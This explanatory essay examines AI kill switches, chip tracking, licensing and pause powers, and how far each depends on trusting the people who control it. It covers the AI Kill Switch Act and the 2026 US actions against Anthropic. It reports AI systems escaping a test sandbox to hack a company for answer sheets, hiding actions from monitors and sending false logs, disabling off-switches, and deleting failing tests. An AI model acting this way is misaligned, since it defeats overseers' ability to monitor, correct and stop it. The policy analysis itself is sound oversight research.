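# What AI shutdown, surveillance and chip-tracking measures assume about the people who control them

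## The measures and the five assumptions they make about their overseers

Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed many ways to stop or restrain dangerous artificial intelligence. Four recurring proposals are kill switches, chip tracking, licensing, and the power to pause development altogether. The overseer of a control is whoever can order, operate or block it, which may be a government, a company or an international body. Whether a control is safe, useless or dangerous can depend on its overseer.

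In 2026 it began to matter in practice who the overseer was. A bill to make chipmakers do more against smuggling cleared a House committee in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A US government order in June led the AI company Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut AI systems down was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

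### The four measures

A kill switch is any technical means of quickly stopping or throttling an AI system, whether through its software, network connection, chips or power supply. It is meant for a system that is already running and doing harm, either on its own or because a criminal is using it. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who calls a local cut-off technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a worldwide one almost impossible. The company that runs the servers controls the switch, and a government can legally command the company to use it through a shutdown order. A government could also control a switch directly. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might need a message from the authorities every minute to keep working. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*,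 by the campaign group ControlAI, argues for switches held by companies and governments, and perhaps an international one, with drills in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months.

Chip tracking means keeping a record of where advanced AI chips are and, in the stronger versions, what they are doing. Washington's stated concern is the smuggling of chips to China despite US export controls. One technique is location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than about 1,500 kilometres away. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists such signals alongside on-site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies. The Commerce Department would be the overseer.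 A tracked chip can also have an off-switch, which is circuitry that stops the chip working unless it holds valid permission from a key holder.

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. This is meant to catch dangerous models before they reach the public, and the overseer would normally be a national regulator. The regulator can block a company simply by not acting, whereas a kill switch stops a model only if someone uses it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that if the US government intends to switch frontier models (the most capable ones) on and off, Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". Rozenshtein also cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which supports letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, provided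 there are protections against political favouritism.

A pause power is the authority to halt frontier development across a whole country, or the world, for a time. No particular model needs to have misbehaved. The worry is the next generation of systems, which might arrive before anyone knows how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked out what this would involve. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separate the halt itself from what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting on demand, and they want the machinery in place first. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the parts:

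- a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing
- monitored data centres that house every sizeable cluster of AI chips
- close tracking of chip production
- limits on research that would let developers get round the ban
- verification that lets rival states check on one another

Enforcing the research limits could mean tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Governments would oversee this jointly and would reach further into scientists' everyday work than under any of the other three measures. The idea has some public support. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll in which half of US adults said development should be paused.

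### Misalignment risk, and why control runs through chips

The main argument for the strongest controls is misalignment risk, which is less familiar than smuggling or criminal misuse. It is the chance that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and causes catastrophe. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Models with different goals can score well, so a model that has learned to be helpful can pass the same tests as one that has learned to look helpful to its graders. If a misaligned system could copy itself or resist being turned off, the mistake would be very hard to undo.

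Experts disagree about how likely this is. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superhuman AI soon, which puts them at the pessimistic end of expert opinion. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported a milder case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup during a test. The case is mixed evidence because, according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI described the test as one that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The testers had therefore prompted the agent to hack, though presumably not to hack the startup.

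Most serious proposals for controlling AI rely on controlling compute, the computing power (chiefly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why.

Compute is detectable, because training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of chips in large data centres that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because an authority can keep a physical chip from a buyer. Nobody can reliably do the same with an algorithm or a trained model. Barnett puts the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few firms make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines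 that only ASML produces. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Those market figures are a few years old, but Barnett still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

Controls on compute can also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, so a regulator could watch these AI chips closely and leave the chips in phones, laptops and cars alone.

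That narrowness may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this continues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Running a model is already much harder to police than training it, because a system that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. To keep the same level of safety, an overseer that begins with power over a handful of giant data centres therefore has to extend it to smaller and smaller clusters.

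The same choke points are also useful to people with worse motives. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, broadly favours such controls but warns that they could also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Abuse-of-oversight risk is the chance that someone uses powers created for controlling AI to repress people, entrench rulers or favour some firms.

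### The five trust assumptions

Sastry and colleagues describe the policymakers who would use these tools as "(ideally legitimate) authorities". The qualification in brackets matters a good deal, and an imaginary regulator, the Office, illustrates why. The Office has one switch, which cuts the power to one data centre where a company runs a very capable model. The law lets the Office use the switch only if that model goes out of control. This arrangement makes people safer only if five things are true of the Office.

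- *Purpose*: the overseer uses the power only for the stated danger. This fails if the Office cuts the power because a newspaper that rents computers in the building has embarrassed a minister.
- *Custody*: only the rightful holder can use the power. A hacker who steals an official's password and turns the data centre off, or locks the Office out of its own switch, has broken this one.
- *Coverage*: the danger lies outside the overseer. Suppose the model that goes wrong is the Office's own, on a machine in its basement that the switch does not reach.
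- *Durability*: later holders will be as trustworthy as the present one. After an election, a new government puts a party loyalist in charge of the Office, and the switch comes with the job.
- *Correction*: someone notices error and abuse and reverses them. Here the Office acts on a faulty alarm, and no court or inspector can make it turn the power back on.

Engineers can help with the assumption about custody, and lawyers can help with the one about purpose. The assumption about durability is harder to address, because the hardware and the statute may both outlast the people whose good character justified them.

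Correction probably matters most, since it limits the damage when one of the others fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. If a court can overrule the Office within a day, the newspaper's blackout is still a scandal, but a short one. However, a kill switch has to be fast to be useful against a runaway model, and courts are slow. Longer review before a shutdown gives the newspaper more protection, but it also gives a runaway model more time to operate.

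### Four kinds of bad overseer

The measures are well suited to a case in which a private lab loses control of a model, the regulator finds out and orders a shutdown, and the lab obeys. With a different regulator, the same case can go wrong in at least four ways. The four overlap, and if durability fails, a good overseer can start to fail in any of these ways.

The overseer may be captured, meaning that an interest other than the public controls it, most obviously a leading AI company. A regulator captured by such a company does not order a shutdown when the company's model misbehaves, because the company would lose money and fall behind competitors. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch" even where building one is easy, and a captured regulator takes on those incentives. It can make things worse than if it did nothing by being strict with every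 other company. Rivals lose their licences, their customers move to the favoured company, and more of the economy comes to depend on the one model that nobody will switch off. Barnett lists company influence among the things that could make governments lose the ability to restrain AI, though he classes it as reversible.

Under an authoritarian overseer, the measures may work exactly as designed. A government that can see who is using large amounts of compute and cut them off can do so to critics as easily as to reckless labs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists surveillance of legitimate research and politically motivated denial of computing among the possible abuses, and cites earlier work by Vipra, who considers a drift toward such abuses likely. These abuses can reduce safety as well as liberty. Sastry and colleagues point out that people whose privacy or access is badly hit have more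 reason to evade the controls. In an emergency, no overseer can stop chips that have been hidden.

Supporters of strong controls take this danger seriously. Barnett and Scher rate their preferred path, an Off Switch followed by a halt, as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for "bad lock-in", their term for harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. They give the same medium rating to a world of light regulation like today's. These ratings are their own judgements and are not based on measurement, so someone who trusts governments less could reasonably rate the halt as worse.

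An insecure overseer may be honest but unable to stop others from taking control of the switch. Sastry and colleagues warn that remote kill switches bring security risks, and that central records of who has which chips would attract attackers. This is especially worrying for misalignment risk, because a model that is very good at breaking into computers is the kind of system the switch exists to stop, and it is also unusually well placed to break into the Office. People easily miss this problem, as the argument over chip tracking shows. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location checks would open holes for attackers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the checks, says that they protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That assurance is mainly about the purpose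 of the checks, rather than whether attackers could exploit them.

Last, the overseer may also be the builder of the dangerous system. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, partly because private companies may be unable to keep very powerful systems safe. One secure project might well keep the technology away from terrorists, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse from a US national project as low for similar reasons. But they rate the risks of loss of control, war and lock-in as high. If the project's model went wrong, the government would have to order itself to shut it down, and the officials making that decision would stand to lose a lead over rival countries. Chip tracking and pause powers would have held back everyone else, including outsiders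 who might have spotted the problem. Even under an international agreement, a government's own project could escape oversight because, as Barnett notes, states may keep large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them.

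## How a government shutdown order would work

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had broken out of a sealed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. According to Semafor, they were trying to get the answer sheets for the hacking test they were taking. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House. The bill would let one cabinet secretary order a company to stop its model.

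### Which companies and which incidents

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Presumably only a handful of companies qualify.

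The bill as it stands does not cover models that anyone can download. Lieu said in a CNBC interview that this is because once a company has released such a model, people can change their copies however they like and the company cannot fix them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill probably also does not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own staff, because the lab does not offer it to anyone else.

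The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means any of these:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
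- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the clause about deaths and damage requires anyone to be hurt. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work has arguably pursued a goal nobody gave it. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which ought to rule out switching off a whole model over a deleted test. Still, a Secretary looking for an incident could probably find one. Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about when a shutdown is justified.

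The bill may not cover the events that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment.

The sponsors also had the June order against Anthropic in mind. They complain in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down models with advanced hacking abilities. But under H.R. 9917, a dangerous ability counts as an incident only if the model has hidden it or done something with it, so the Secretary could not have used the new power in that case. Nothing in the bill would stop Commerce from using the export law again.

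### From the order to the courtroom

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. All four officials are in the executive branch and the President can dismiss any of them, so consultation is a weak check if the President wants the shutdown.

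An order could require a company to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Companies would have to build these capabilities under rules that the Secretary writes within 90 days of the bill's enactment. In writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill does not require the rules to include those milder steps.

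A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, tell users as far as it can and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, which government inspectors then check. It must also preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so it could restart the model after a mistaken shutdown. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold could lose a year's AI revenue by defying an order for 25 days.

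Suppose a company receives a shutdown order at noon on a Monday. It has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. The petition goes to the same Secretary who issued the order, who has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't respond in that time, the petition is denied, so the company can lose its appeal by noon the following Monday without receiving a reason.

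The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order, but must file within 60 days. The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and the court has no deadline to rule. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case, though judges may well hesitate if the government says this would bring a dangerous AI back online.

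Only the company can use these routes. A hospital whose software depends on the model gets notice of the shutdown, if practicable, but has no right under the bill to contest it.

### What the bill assumes about the Secretary

The clause on suspending accounts is the easiest to use for another purpose. Companies must be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, or merely of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. A suspension order can come only after an incident and must be proportionate, but the bill does not require that the suspended user had anything to do with the incident.

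A Secretary could declare an incident because a model had misled a monitoring tool, then include an advocacy group's account in the order because the group might break the terms of service. If the company sued, a court would probably strike out that part of the order as disproportionate. But the company would have to use money and political goodwill to defend one customer, and the customer has no right to petition. This part of the bill therefore relies on the Secretary to act honestly and on the company to be willing to sue.

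Custody of the switch is more secure because the company's own staff operate it. A hacker who broke into the Secretary's account could not trigger a shutdown directly but might still send a convincing fake order. The bill has no rule for proving that an order is genuine or for securing the shutdown mechanism, although it tells the cybersecurity agency to publish voluntary standards that could cover both.

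The definition of loss of control depends on what the developer or operator intended, so it also assumes that danger comes from systems that depart from those intentions. If an operator tells a system to attack a power grid and it obeys, then on the natural reading nobody has lost control of it. The clause on deaths and damage would not apply either, however many people died, because the operator intended the attack. An order might still be possible if the system hid what it was doing from a monitor. The bill therefore mostly leaves out obedient systems controlled by people who mean harm. A government running its own model is unlikely to meet the revenue test in any case.

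Later Secretaries would inherit this power and could change part of its scope. Every year the Secretary must update by rule which companies and technologies the bill covers, weighing listed factors such as the burden on small firms and any others "the Secretary determines relevant". A Secretary could try to use these updates to exempt a favoured company or to bring a critic under the bill. The Secretary cannot change what counts as an incident, which the statute defines. The bill sets no end date for the power or for individual orders, so a model would stay off until the Secretary lifted the order or a court intervened.

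Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a shutdown had been a mistake. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, including the determination behind it, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. All nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws, whether or not it is sensitive. Some secrecy is justified because an incident report may describe a security hole that other people could exploit. But a journalist who doubted that an incident had happened could not use disclosure laws to get the company's account of it.

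### The case for a fast decision by one official

The sponsors mainly argue that the government needs "clear authority and process" before a model seriously goes rogue. Lieu points out that the bill does not slow development, because it applies after a company has built its model, and compares the bill to crash testing for cars. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows strong support for making companies build a switch, but little about whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when companies use it.

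Neither congressman defends giving the decision to a single official in his launch statement, but the case for it is easy to make. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), a response could fail because people do not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could add to the delay by deceiving or coercing them. If three agencies all had to consent, the system would need to mislead only one of them to hold up the order.

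The same reasoning also counts against the bill, because no other official can use its power if the Secretary will not. An AI system, or a company with friends in government, could therefore prevent a shutdown by persuading the Secretary alone. Having a single decision-maker helps if honest officials might hesitate, but not if the Secretary has been captured.

Companies also have 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, which could delay the Secretary's use of an emergency power. The need for speed explains why an order should take effect before any appeal, but not why the Secretary should hear the appeal. The model would already be off by then, and an independent reviewer could decide the appeal in the same five days.

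Other critics doubt the switch itself. Semafor reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off-switches. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) calls the scenario behind the bill science fiction.

### Rival proposals

Several other governments and legislators have taken up the idea, and they differ about who should act first. Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on 18 September 2026. The press widely linked it to a kill switch, but it created no power to shut anything down. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the order convened experts to recommend changes to state law within two months, and their brief included a kill switch that independent verifiers would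 continually test. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that this revived part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The panel's recommendations, released on 18 November, include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this authority when a company refuses to contain a system itself, a condition that H.R. 9917 lacks. The panel also recommends cutting the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

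California's plan relies more on outside auditors, so it also depends on their honesty. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep the labs happy so that the labs continue working with them. The panel therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies. That would reduce the labs' influence over the auditors and increase the state's, which is an improvement only if the state is more trustworthy than the labs.

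The plan also illustrates durability, because Newsom asked for the shutdown power but will not be the first governor to hold it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

H.R. 9917 is one of several bills in Congress that would require kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a bill from Representative Tom Kean among the recent proposals. Lieu said in August that H.R. 9917 had to pass this year, but that now looks unlikely. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three emergency-shutdown proposals in California and Congress on 23 November, and none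 had become law.

The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch of its own, Hale (2026) reported in September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in that headline gives a reason to doubt a British switch, which would not stop superintelligent systems built in the United States. Other countries worry that Washington can switch off models they depend on. According to a Politico report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". H.R. 9917 gives foreign customers no more say than American ones.

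### Who would have to carry out the order

A valid order works only if it reaches someone who can stop the system. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possible interventions into levels, from chips and buildings through the network to the software. Each level has an owner with technical control, who may not be the company that built the model. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network provider could block a single internet address or cut the links between many, and an infrastructure operator could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

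The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, stopping it may take several broad measures at once, with more disruption for everyone else. Before issuing an order, officials therefore need to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. H.R. 9917 directs them to verify compliance but gives them little help with finding the system.

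Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses as a ladder of six rungs, from the most precise to the most costly:

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully |
| 2. Disconnect the system and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
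| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or does not respond, or someone has compromised it |
| 5. Force network providers to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

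Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's electricity fast enough, which is what many people imagine a "kill switch" would do, because neither federal nor state law gives officials a swift way to order it. Cutting grid power also might not stop the system, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on their own backup power. They consider the courts the realistic route when a company will not act, and the grid a weak backstop. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe, so the legal finding matters most for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can identify.

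Colgan and colleagues illustrate such a case with an invented company. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

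Under H.R. 9917 this would almost certainly be a covered incident, because the agent is concealing its actions from a monitor. But the Secretary can give orders only to a covered company. The firm running the agent is probably too small to qualify. The developer may be large enough, but it cannot turn the agent off. The data-centre operator could turn it off, but renting out space for computers does not bring it under the bill. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

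Congress could close the gap by letting the Secretary give orders to data centres, internet carriers and power companies. The Secretary could then stop the rogue agent, but could also take a hospital or a newspaper offline, because most of these companies' customers have nothing to do with AI.

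## How the US government used its powers over Anthropic in 2026

Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, but US officials already hold powers that can cut an AI company off from its customers. In 2026 they used two of these powers against Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department later used export law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, after researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass one model's safeguards.

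These cases are better evidence of what officials use such powers for, and how their decisions are corrected, than an imaginary regulator would be. But they involve one company and one administration, so they are a poor guide to how often officials misuse such powers.

### The blacklisting

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and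 Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

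On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is too valuable to do without.

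Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

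An order with a weak legal basis can do a lot of damage before a judge reviews it. Agencies acted without waiting for the paperwork. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had dropped, suspended or prohibited Claude, although the law Hegseth cited gave the Pentagon no authority over any of them. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

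### Two courts reach different answers

Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). In the final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. According to Gellis and Masnick (2026), Lin set the designation aside and made the injunction permanent.

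The law at issue in California was written to counter foreign sabotage. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. The Secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. People propose safeguards like these for AI shutdown powers, but here they did not work. The government conceded procedural errors in court, and Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures it had considered.

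The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the social media posts. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. A conversation before the announcement could have corrected the mistake, which is partly why Lin found that Anthropic should have had a hearing first.

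Michael also wrote in the memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin read this alongside Hegseth's post, in which he accused the company of "arrogance", and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The government's other conduct also suggested this motive. Within weeks of the label, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on a new model with strong hacking abilities, which would be odd if they suspected the company of sabotage.

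The government's best argument was about trust. At a hearing in July, its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If so, the military has to rely on the supplier's good faith whenever it installs a new version. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The government also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use.

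This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that it could. But it does not explain why Veterans Affairs also had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes fighter jet parts could not use Claude to write advertisements.

The government appealed the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then asked the appeals court to wait for the second case, in the D.C. Circuit, which went much better for the government.

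That case concerned a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

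Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions, so Anthropic's honest intentions did not matter. The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon heard Anthropic's objections afterwards and rejected them.

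Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deliberate subversion and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

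The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. The D.C. majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Lin rejected that explanation, partly because government lawyers had said the risk would remain whatever the contract's terms. That implies signing on 27 February would not have prevented the exclusion.

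Lin seems to be right about the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, which went far beyond what a contract dispute could justify. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the contract dispute might have been enough to justify that.

The disagreement also affects how much protection a legal limit on purpose can give. On the D.C. majority's reading, a Secretary can lawfully exclude a company that honestly refuses a contract term. The assumption of purpose can then fail without anyone breaking the law, because Congress defined the danger too broadly.

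### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against being used this way. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend their systems.

Three days later, on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

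The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce's order therefore led to a worldwide shutdown, although as written it did not restrict most Americans' access. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

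Commerce's export-control bureau used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, so Commerce could impose the licence requirement with fewer checks than it would face in granting a licence.

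Commerce's authority to send this letter is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. More fundamentally, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a question and reads an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau itself has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

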